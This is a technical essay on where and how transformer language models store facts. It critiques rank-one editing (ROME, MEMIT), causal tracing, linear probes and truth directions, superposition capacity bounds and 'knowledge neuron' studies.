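
Meng and colleagues wrote that their evidence suggests an accurate understanding of both where and how a model stores facts. One way to spell out the argument about rank is:

1. A rank-one weight change alters the fact.
2. A change that alters a fact shows how the model stores it.
3. So the model stores the fact at rank one.

The trouble begins with how little it takes for a rank-one change to alter an output. For any matrix W, any non-zero key k and any target v, the matrix

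$$W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

sends k to exactly v, and the added term has rank one. This is as true of a matrix of random numbers as of a trained layer, and it holds for facts that the model never learned. No change other than zero has a lower rank. Once an experimenter has settled on one layer and one key, the rank of the edit is certain before anyone runs the model. If the experimenter wanted to choose the outputs for five independent keys, the smallest sufficient change would generally have rank five. The rank reflects how many keys the experimenter constrains. It isn't a discovery about how training stored the fact.

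Gradient descent can adjust all d numbers in z to raise the probability of one answer, and in practice it nearly always finds a v\* that makes the model name the new object. The algebra does not guarantee that such a v\* exists.

Generalization and specificity are where the edit could really fail. A different key k′ receives the fraction

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

of the change. For the edit to generalize, this fraction has to be near one when the same subject appears in other wording. For it to be specific, the fraction has to be near zero for other subjects. Neither follows from linear algebra.

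*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a subject's key in GPT-J changes when the prompt is rephrased. The average cosine similarity between the original and rephrased keys (their dot product after scaling both to length one) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also generalized worse. In one test, the model answered 92.5% of rephrased questions correctly after edits at layer 5, but only 31.7% after edits at layer 20. All of these edits had rank one, so rank can't explain why some generalized better than others.

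### One key for everything about the subject

The key that ROME uses for an edit depends little on the relation. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation comes after the subject. The model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, so at "Jordan" it has no information about whether the prompt will be about his sport, birthplace or team, and the key is the same in all three cases. If the relation comes first, the key can depend on it, but ROME averages the key over random preceding text, which removes most of that dependence.

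The edit therefore replaces the layer's whole output for Michael Jordan, which may carry many of his attributes at once. The penalty on "{subject} is a" protects some of them, but it uses only one prompt. The optimization of v\* makes this an edit to his sport rather than to everything about him.

A rank-one edit can cover several triples, as Sanderson's hand-built neuron could. If we use ROME to change Jordan's sport and then his birthplace, in the same layer and with the same key, the two updates share an input direction, so their sum still has rank one. With ROME, the rank of the weight change therefore depends on how many subjects we edit, not how many triples, and "a fact is rank one" could equally be stated as "everything this layer outputs about a subject is rank one". This fits the evidence that middle layers add many attributes to a subject's vector, but it gives no reason to think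 that each triple has its own rank-one term.

### The best layer to edit and the layer that holds the fact

Inferring how a fact is stored from how it can be altered also assumes that edits work best where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information each layer carried, then measured how well ROME could overwrite the fact at that layer.

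At layer 6, the default for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for example in layers 1–3 and 16–20, but edits in the usual layers still changed them.

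Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighboring subjects, used other editing methods, or erased facts instead of replacing them. Tracing helped most when the editing task used the same noised subject as tracing does, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

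They suggest that a strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can override what five or ten other layers have contributed. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the earlier conjecture of Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could hold any fact. If a fact can be written to almost any layer, a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer before.

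These findings do not invalidate causal tracing, which measures which activations carry the information during a run. Hase and colleagues argue that this is a different question from where best to intervene. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, but they compared averages over many facts. Those averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact does not help choose which layer to edit.

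A related experiment shows that a successful edit can be misleading. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied whether a 7-billion-parameter model's tendency to answer truthfully is located in a few attention heads. An established method had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. Editing those 16 with the same method worked far better than editing random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence of localization.

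Wang and Veitch then trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set of heads. At the selected heads, it worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads' output matrices, but it often worked just as well at random heads. When they edited single heads, 5 of 24 random ones each matched the full fine-tuning. The original contrast had come from weak edits that happened to suit the selected heads. This shows that an edit's success should be compared with the best edit elsewhere before anyone treats it as evidence of location. The result isn't direct evidence about ROME, because truthfulness is a broad behavior rather than a fact, and attention heads are not MLP layers.

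### What happens to the old answer

An edit could replace the old fact, or it could leave the old fact in place and add a stronger competing one. At the edited layer, ROME completely replaces the output for k\*, since the update subtracts Wk\* and adds v\*, but other layers may still contribute the old answer.

He et al. found that in 46% of cases the original answer remained among the ten most probable tokens after an edit. They suggest that ROME adds a competing signal instead of erasing the old knowledge. The figure alone is only suggestive, because when a question asks for a country, the model gives many countries a fairly high probability. "France" could therefore be in the top ten even if the edit had erased the original fact.

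In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the new object of a ROME edit from the edited weights, without access to the prompt or the original matrix. They trained other weights in the model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with its new object. On held-out edits, the model output the right object 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 96% for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and 91% for Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

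They also found the edit in the singular value decomposition of the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the term with the largest singular value pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J it was 0.77. In Llama 3 it was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the top terms. Deleting top terms removed the edit and often brought back the original output:

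| Model | Original output restored, top term deleted | Original output restored, best result with up to 15 terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% |

ROME adds a matrix to W, so subtracting the same matrix restores W exactly, and the old fact with it. This would happen even if the edit had cancelled the old fact perfectly, so recovering the fact doesn't show whether it was still affecting the edited model.

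Youssef and colleagues provide better evidence for a different claim, that an edit doesn't look like a fact learned in training. A linear memory filled to capacity has the singular values of random noise, with no visible trace of individual facts. An edited fact, at least in the GPT models, can be the most prominent component of the matrix. The researchers think they could identify the new object mainly because ROME makes it far too probable. If an edited fact is this unusual, its rank is a poor guide to how the model stores other facts.

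### Reverse and two-hop questions

ROME edits work in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the added term in the formula responds to the Space Needle's key, which a prompt that mentions only Seattle does not produce. This limits what we can call an edited belief, but it doesn't show that editing one fact takes more than rank one, since the reversed sentence is a different triple.

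Questions that combine two facts are more revealing. For example, answering "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" takes one step from the tallest building to the Burj Khalifa, and another from the Burj Khalifa to the United Arab Emirates. He and colleagues edited one of the two facts in GPT-J, then asked about each fact separately and asked the combined question. The prompts encouraged the model to answer directly, without writing out the intermediate step.

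| Fact edited, at layer 5 | Edited fact, rephrased | Unedited fact | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step (which building is tallest) | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| Second step (where the building is) | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |

In both cases the model usually answered the two single questions correctly and still failed the combined one. The reasons appear to differ.

When the edit concerned the second step, the edited layer probably came too early. The text never contains the name "Burj Khalifa", so the model has to identify the building internally, and earlier research that He and colleagues cite suggests that this takes several layers. By then the computation has passed layer 5, where the Burj Khalifa's key would have triggered the edit. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy on the combined question from 3.9% to 10.0%, even though accuracy on the edited fact fell to 28.1%.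 If the model wrote the building's name before answering, the name should trigger the edit normally.

When the edit changed the first step of a two-hop question, the model tended to give the new first-step answer instead of the final one. For example, a model edited to say that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower would answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. In a separate count, the unedited model answered 121 two-hop questions correctly, and the model edited at layer 5 answered 85. When the researchers excluded the first-step answer from the output, the edited model also reached 121. So for early edits, most of the loss seems to come from the strength of the edit, not from a failure to connect the facts. Excluding that answer hardly helped after edits at layer 20.

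He and colleagues also wrote the same fact into six layers, ranging from layer 5 to layer 20. Average accuracy on combined questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. If trained models need copies of a fact at several depths to use it in answering such questions, a single rank-one term describes at most one of those copies.

### Damage to other facts

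Specificity on CounterFact fell by only three or four percentage points, but that test covers a narrow set of neighbors. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, built an artificial world in which every fact has known consequences. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three different circles, and each fact states which entity is one to four places away from another in a given circle. In a two-layer transformer trained on these facts, the internal vectors for the entities formed rings that mirrored the circles.

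The researchers then used ROME to change single facts. When the new answer was one place around the circle from the true one, recall of the facts that the edit was supposed to preserve fell by 1.9 percentage points. It fell by 66.7 points at two places and by 75.4 at four. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Edits also distorted the distances between the entities' vectors, and this distortion rose about fifteenfold as the edit distance went from one to four. Across the corrective edits, the distortion correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). The researchers call the effect *representation shattering*.

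A two-layer model with so few entities is an extreme case, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what would happen in a large model. Nishi and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B, where the vectors for the twelve months also form a ring. As they moved the edited answers further from the correct month, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined. That experiment used 36 edits in batches of four, so it doesn't show what one rank-one edit would do.

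The toy result still bears on how facts are stored. If each fact had its own separate term, replacing one should leave the others intact apart from some cross-talk. In the toy model, many facts depend on one shared arrangement of vectors, so a rank-one edit can damage that arrangement and, with it, most of what the model could recall.

### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. In each layer, MEMIT computes one update for the whole batch:

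$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the wanted and current outputs. $C_0$ corresponds to ROME's $C$, with a weight that sets how strongly the edit protects old associations.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME imposes the new key–value pair as an exact constraint, while MEMIT only minimizes a squared error. But for a single fact in a single layer, the two updates are multiples of each other. MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(1 + q)$, where $q = k_*^\top C_0^{-1} k_*$. It therefore has the same rank and input direction but falls slightly short of the target.

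MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, because tracing implicated the whole range and earlier work had found that smaller weight changes do less damage. It first finds the residual vector that would convey the new fact at layer 8. Then it edits the layers in order, dividing the remaining change equally among the layers left to edit. MEMIT therefore uses six rank-one terms in six matrices to change one fact. ROME can alter the same fact with one, so the number of terms depends on the editing method.

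For 10,000 facts from a question-answering data set, GPT-J gave the following results.

| Method | Edited fact | Paraphrase | Unrelated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After the sequence of ROME edits, the model could no longer answer even unrelated questions. One likely reason is that ROME computes C once, from ordinary text, so it does nothing special to protect the keys of earlier edits, whereas MEMIT includes all the new keys in $K_1 K_1^\top$.

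MEMIT has limits too when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to the same model. ROME kept installing new facts until the model suddenly collapsed. MEMIT lasted much longer, but some of its edits failed, and its specificity declined steadily as edits accumulated.

GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the update to each matrix can have rank at most 4,096. Each update stores part of each of the 10,000 edited facts, so the facts have to share directions, as they do in the linear memory.

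### A usable point of control

Defenders of editing can grant most of these objections and still argue that early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token play a role in recalling facts. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, edits at other tokens or in late layers generalized poorly or affected the wrong subjects. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped to reveal the role of those layers at that token. The result in Mamba suggests that the token's importance isn't specific to transformers. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that any model that processes text from beginning to end will tend to recall facts there, because the end of a name is the first point where recognizing the subject is both possible and useful.

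A precise edit that generalizes shows that the layer is a usable place to change a model's answers, which was not guaranteed. By the early or middle layers, the model has formed a key that is fairly stable across wordings and distinct enough from the keys of other subjects, and later layers can turn a vector written there into the right words. But the edit's success is mainly evidence about how the model identifies Michael Jordan. The link to basketball that the model learned in training could be in that layer, in several others, or in a pattern that he shares with other athletes, and the same edit would work in each case.

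## How many directions are needed to read a fact out

An edit writes an answer into the residual stream, and later layers turn the answer into a word. Researchers separately study how much of the residual stream the answer occupies by training decoders on a model's activations.

### The rank-constrained probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. For a relation with m possible answers, a linear probe has a weight vector and usually a bias for each answer. It computes m scores from the activation x and picks the answer with the highest:

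$$s = W^\top x + c, \qquad W = AB$$

A has r columns, as in the definition of read-out dimension. The researcher trains one probe with r = 1, another with r = 2, and so on, until accuracy stops improving.

Accuracy has to be measured on examples the probe was not trained on, because a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional residual stream can usually fit any labels, even random ones, for up to about 4,000 examples.

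A relation with m possible answers also never needs more than m − 1 directions. Subtracting one answer's weight vector from all of them changes every score by the same amount, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The subtracted answer's own vector becomes zero, which leaves at most m − 1 independent vectors. If the possible answers are three sports, for example, two directions are enough, however the model represents athletes.

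### Any number of answers can fit on one line

The minimum can be much lower than m − 1. Suppose that answer a sits at position $t_a$ along a single direction u, and let t = u · x be the position of the activation. Give each answer the score

$$s_a = 2\,t_a\,t - t_a^2 = t^2 - (t - t_a)^2$$

The t² term is the same for every answer, so the answer whose position is nearest to t scores highest. Every weight vector is a multiple of u, so W has rank one however large m is. For example, with basketball at −1, baseball at 0 and tennis at 1, the scores are −2t − 1, 0 and 2t − 1. At t = 1 these are −3, 0 and 1, so tennis scores highest.

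Without the biases $-t_a^2$, only the answers with the largest and smallest coefficients could get the highest score when we use one direction. Two directions are enough without biases because we can arrange the answers around a circle, as in Wong's example of a rank-two matrix that picks out n different points.

When a linear decoder needs many directions, it is because of noise, never because of the amount of information alone. If 1,000 answers are evenly spaced along a line segment of length 2, neighbors are about 0.002 apart, and an error of just over 0.001 can produce the wrong answer. The activations for two basketball players are never exactly the same, since the players differ in nationality, era and much else. These differences act as noise for a decoder that only needs the sport.

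With more directions, the answers can be farther apart. A ball of radius 1 in r dimensions can hold at least $(1/\delta)^r$ points that are δ or more apart. Therefore, 1,000 answers can be 0.1 apart in three dimensions and 0.5 apart in ten. A decoder with ten directions could tolerate about 250 times as much error as one with a single direction.

The same trade-off applies to features that occupy several dimensions, such as the ring of months that Nishi and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. On an ideal ring of radius 1, neighboring months are 0.52 apart. If we project the ring onto a line, the months can still have twelve different positions, but the closest two are at most 0.09 apart, and December is no longer next to both November and January. One direction can therefore identify the month in a noiseless model, but preserving the circular arrangement requires two directions.

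### Transformers and state-space models

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used the rank-constrained probe to compare transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using attention. Their data came from LAMA T-REx, which pairs facts from 41 Wikidata relations with Wikipedia sentences that express them. They trained probes on up to 10,000 examples per relation and tested them on a held-out fifth.

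Probes of equal rank were about equally accurate on the two kinds of model in every layer. This indicates that the architectures need similar numbers of directions, but it doesn't establish a single number of dimensions that a fact occupies. An average over relations can also hide large differences between them.

Removing the top *principal components*, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, lowered probe accuracy by similar amounts in the transformers and the state-space models. Keeping only the top components also had similar effects in both. This is surprising because the first component accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in the transformers, while the state-space models spread their variance much more evenly. If that dominant direction carried most of the factual content, removing it should have lowered the transformers' accuracy more. Ben-Artzy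 and Schwartz infer that the direction reflects some broader property of the transformer's space and is not the main axis for facts.

These probes read the activation at the last token of the object. In one of the sentences, "Historical records of Western culture in Europe begin with Ancient Greece and Ancient Rome", the probe reads the activation at "Europe", and the correct output is also "Europe". The token's embedding identifies the answer, so a probe could succeed on a model that stores no facts about geography. The measured rank is the number of directions needed to distinguish the answer words in context.

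How much a fully trained probe gains over a single simple direction can depend on which token's activation is read. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared the two on pairs of true and false statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It used AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. When each statement ended with a period and the activation was read there, the probe's AUC was higher by 0.094 on average. Without the period, the last token was the answer word, and the advantage shrank to 0.016. Vicidomini concluded that the apparent one-dimensional truth signal was really the identity of that word.

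### From the subject to the answer

A better test of recall reads the activation at the subject, before the answer appears. In 2023, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one affine map per relation could replace the rest of the model's computation:

$$\hat{o} = \beta\,W_r\,s + b_r$$

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $\hat o$ approximates the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the next word. The researchers computed a matrix of derivatives, which describes how small changes in s change the model's output, and averaged it over eight examples rather than training the map on pairs of subjects and answers. These derivatives underestimate larger changes, so the constant β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for this.

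The tests covered 47 relations and used only subjects for which the model gives the right answer. For 48% of the relations, a linear map reproduced the model's prediction for most subjects. In GPT-J, the map agreed with the model on about 80% of athletes' sports and 85% of countries' capitals, but only about 43% of people's occupations. For company CEOs, no linear method tested agreed with the model on more than 6%, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

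The failures were worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly and reliably at one layer, and that the model then relies on something more complicated. This agrees with the geometry above, since fitting more answers into the same space makes the margins smaller. However, the map also came from only eight examples, so for one-to-one relations it had to work for answers that weren't in those examples.

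The researchers also varied the rank of the map. Its agreement with the model improved up to a rank of about 256 and then stayed flat. A relation can therefore need far more than one direction while using only a small part of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. A probe trained only to choose the right answer could need fewer directions than this map, which has to approximate a whole activation vector.

Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to test whether the model uses these directions. They tried to make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar by computing the change in s that the map would turn into the difference between "trumpet" and "guitar", adding it to the Miles Davis activation, and letting the model continue. For many relations, such edits worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with that of a real guitarist. The edits needed a low-rank inverse because inverting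 the smallest singular values amplifies noise. Beyond rank 256, the edits became less successful.

The map can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. When a prompt contained the same false statement twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, GPT-J completed a third statement correctly 2% of the time. When applied to the last mention of the subject, the map ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

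In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with trained probes and larger data sets. Their probe, limited to rank 512, mapped the subject's activation directly to the output vector of the answer's first token. They tested it on subjects absent from the probe's training data, in five models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Scores were highest roughly 50–80% of the way through the network.

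They also tested three of the models on T-REx, using only facts for which the right first token was among the model's top three predictions. The probe ranked the right token first for 53–55% of these facts. Always guessing a relation's most common answer would have been right for 14–18%. So a linear probe at the subject can read out many answers before the text states them, but it misses nearly half of these facts. For the ones it misses, a linear probe at that position may fail at every rank, though more training data or another layer might recover some of them.

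We also can't infer much about the minimum from a limit of 512. Ravfogel and colleagues had only 442 films and trained on 80% of them, about 354, so the limit was higher than the number of training films and could hardly constrain the probe.

### Numbers that take several dimensions

A year of birth is a single number, so it might occupy a single direction. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested this for birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each property, they asked models about 1,000 well-known entities, recorded the activation at the end of each entity's name, and predicted the model's answer from it.

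*Partial least squares* is a regression method that finds directions one at a time, choosing each because it varies together with the target. In Llama 2 13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, seven directions found this way predicted 91% of the variance in birth years. Across the models studied, two to three directions gave 80% of the best achievable fit, and two to six gave 95%.

Moving an activation along these directions changed the answer. Llama 2 correctly gives 1902 as Karl Popper's year of birth. Moving the activation for Popper along the first direction produced answers ranging from 1619 to 1941, and moving it along the fifth produced answers from 1880 to 2012. The second direction raised the answer to 1955 but never lowered it.

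This is good evidence that several directions affect the same number, but it doesn't give a read-out dimension of two to six. A linear regression with one output always ends up as a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. With k directions $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,(w_i \cdot x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,w_i\Big) \cdot x$$

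up to a constant. The decoder needs several directions to *find* the right combination, but once it has found it, it reads only one. Since each $w_i$ can overlap with the direction that the model itself uses, pushing along any of them could move the answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies correct and incorrect answers, makes a related distinction between the dimension of the cloud that activations form and the dimension needed to classify them.

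### Truth and what the model knows

The same distinction matters for research on whether a model represents a statement as true. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, tested 14 small models, most with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each pair of statements, he subtracted the false statement's activation from the true one's. He took the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences and compared it with a probe trained on the full activations. The AUC scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows.

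| Pairs of statements | Single axis | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs about common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model could complete only 32% of the CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini argues that truth is concentrated in one direction when the model knows the facts and more spread out when it doesn't. In his view, the gap is much larger on the mixed set because different kinds of statement have different truth directions.

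The evidence that knowing the facts narrows the gap between axis and probe is weak. The gap grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 when the facts become less familiar. Vicidomini also reports that the gap shrinks within each family of models as the share of known facts rises, but his figures only partly support this. The two Llama 3.2 models fit the pattern. The two Gemma models show the opposite, with a gap of 0.098 for the one that knows 36% of the facts and 0.007 for the one that knows 34%. The two Granite models also slightly contradict the pattern.

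A probe for true versus false computes w · x + b, so it reads one direction, just as the single axis does. The gap between their results therefore doesn't measure a number of dimensions. The probe does better because training can find a direction that avoids irrelevant variation, while the axis is the direction where the differences are largest. By the rank measure, every result in the table uses one direction. How easily a simple method finds a good direction may change with knowledge.

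Negation gives clearer evidence of a second dimension. In the same model, an axis fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always got the negated ones backwards. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine similarity of −0.415. Their combined direction still scored 0.954 on negated statements, so one direction is enough to read truth from both kinds of statement, even though the representation varies along two directions.

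A direction that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer and the type of task, and that instructing the model to judge correctness changes how well probes generalize.

### Whether a single fact has its own direction

These measurements all concern relations or properties across many subjects. Every basketball player would share a direction for "plays basketball", so it isn't a direction for the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Toy models suggest two quite different possibilities for single facts.

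In the first, the network gives each memorized item its own direction. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition* on small, fixed data sets. Such a network arranges its features as the corners of a polygon when it has plenty of data. When it was trained on very few examples, it overfitted. Its features looked disordered, and the training examples, now in superposition, formed the polygon instead.

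The closest equivalent in a language model is probably a passage it has memorized word for word. A fact is different because it appears in many wordings and shares its subject, relation and object with other facts. These shared parts allow the network to represent the fact without a direction used only for that fact.

The toy experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues show this second possibility. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 entities and up to 16 relations, each of which matched every entity at random with another, for a maximum of 65,536 facts. When the network could learn the entities' vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize all 65,536. When the input vectors stayed fixed at random values, it needed 512.

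The learned vector for a subject was close to a sum of its encoded answers, with a different encoding for each relation. For each relation, one linear map could read the answer out of the subject's vector, even for subjects not used to fit the map. When the researchers changed a subject's vector to encode a different answer for one relation, the model output the new answer, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.

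The MLP selected the answer for the relation being asked about. To test this, the researchers froze the trained network, made up new random facts, and built subject vectors that encoded the new answers. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, which it couldn't have done if it had stored the original facts itself.

In this arrangement, the component that represents "plays basketball" depends on the relation and the answer but not on the subject, so subjects with the same answer would share it. The fact about Jordan is the presence of that component in his vector, and removing the fact takes a rank-one change to the table of subject vectors.

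The errors of networks that were too small are consistent with this explanation. A network with 48 dimensions and 16 relations answered 59% of questions correctly. The answers within one subject's vector had started to interfere with each other, so in 84% of its errors the network gave the right subject's answer to a different relation. Random guessing would do this only 0.4% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues verified this mechanism by intervention only in networks trained on random facts. Their probes of pretrained models are correlational, so they show that answers are linearly available in the subject's activation, but not that the model selects them by this mechanism. Still, the toy result shows that a network can recall every triple perfectly without a separate direction for each one.

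### How many readable directions fit

If a model did give every fact its own direction, there might be room for them. The relevant limit depends less on how many facts exist than on how many are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features in d dimensions, of which at most k are active on any input. The activation is a sum of the active features' vectors $a_j$, each multiplied by its strength $z_j$. A linear decoder for feature i uses a vector $b_i$ and obtains

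$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

As in the linear associative memory, the second part is cross-talk. Garg and colleagues require the decoder to recover every feature to within ε for every combination of k active features. In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and add up, so each has to be smaller than about ε/k. Random unit vectors achieve this if d is proportional to $k^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

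They also proved that no other arrangement does much better, because any linear decoding scheme needs d to be at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. Non-linear decoders can work with about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions. Requiring facts to be linearly readable therefore takes more dimensions, even if a bias and a standard activation function follow the linear step.

For features that are either on or off, an error below 1/2 is enough to tell the two states apart. With that error, the proof for random vectors guarantees room for about $e^{d/16k^2}$ features. For the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3, this gives:

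| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 trillion |
| 7 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 2,200 |

The last figure is below 12,288, the number of directions that would fit if all were perpendicular, so the guarantee is useless at that point. This could matter for facts because the activation at the end of Michael Jordan's name may carry dozens of his attributes at once.

But the guarantee covers the worst combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier to read. Two random vectors in 12,288 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.009. With 20 other features active, overlaps of random sign add up to about 0.04, far below the threshold of 1/2. If rare errors are acceptable, a model could keep many more features readable than the table suggests. The bounds also assume that an activation is exactly a sum of feature vectors, which is a hypothesis about language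 models.

Even for a feature that fits this hypothesis, "its direction" could mean the vector that represents it or the vector that reads it, a distinction Garg and colleagues make. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "plays basketball" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "born in Brooklyn" adds (1, 1). These vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but (1, −1) and (0, 1) respectively read the two features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. In many dimensions, the vector that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the one that reads it. The two have to point in nearly the same direction only if both have length close to one and the decoding error is small.

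## How many neurons take part in looking up a fact

A linear decoder can detect "basketball" in the residual stream at the end of Michael Jordan's name, but it doesn't show how the model put it there. Neurons in the early layers have to turn the two name tokens into a vector that contains the sport. This could take one neuron, as in Sanderson's hand-built example, or tens of thousands.

### Neurons as memory entries

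The case for a small number starts from a way of writing an MLP layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $k_j$ contains neuron j's input weights and $v_j$ its output weights (the formula omits biases). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted each neuron as a memory entry. Its input weights are the key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value. Each of these keys belongs to a single neuron, whereas the key in rank-one editing is the activation of all the layer's neurons together.

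Graduate students examined 160 randomly chosen neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they looked for recurring patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

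So single neurons do respond to recognizable things, but few of these are facts, and a layer's output rarely comes from one neuron. A typical text activated 10–50% of a layer's neurons, or about 400 to 2,000. Geva and colleagues also found that, for each layer, the token the whole layer favored most differed from the token favored most by any of its neurons in at least 68% of examples.

### Knowledge neurons

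Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The version they studied has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They gave each neuron the score

$$\text{Attr}_j = \bar w_j \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w_j)\, d\alpha$$

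where $\bar w_j$ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is w. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the estimated changes in probability. Since no other neuron is adjusted along the way, the exact integral is $P(\bar w_j) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from silencing that neuron alone.

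"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution score was at least a fifth of a prompt's highest score on at least 70% of the prompts for the same fact. For each relation, it then raised or lowered the 70% threshold until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The average over 27,738 facts was 4.13. Because the threshold was adjusted to produce a small number, this average is not evidence that a fact occupies about four neurons.

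These neurons do affect the answer. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. But a 29% reduction would only take a probability of 0.60 down to 0.43, so much of the answer's probability must come from elsewhere. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons probably respond to the relation, or to an answer that many subjects share.

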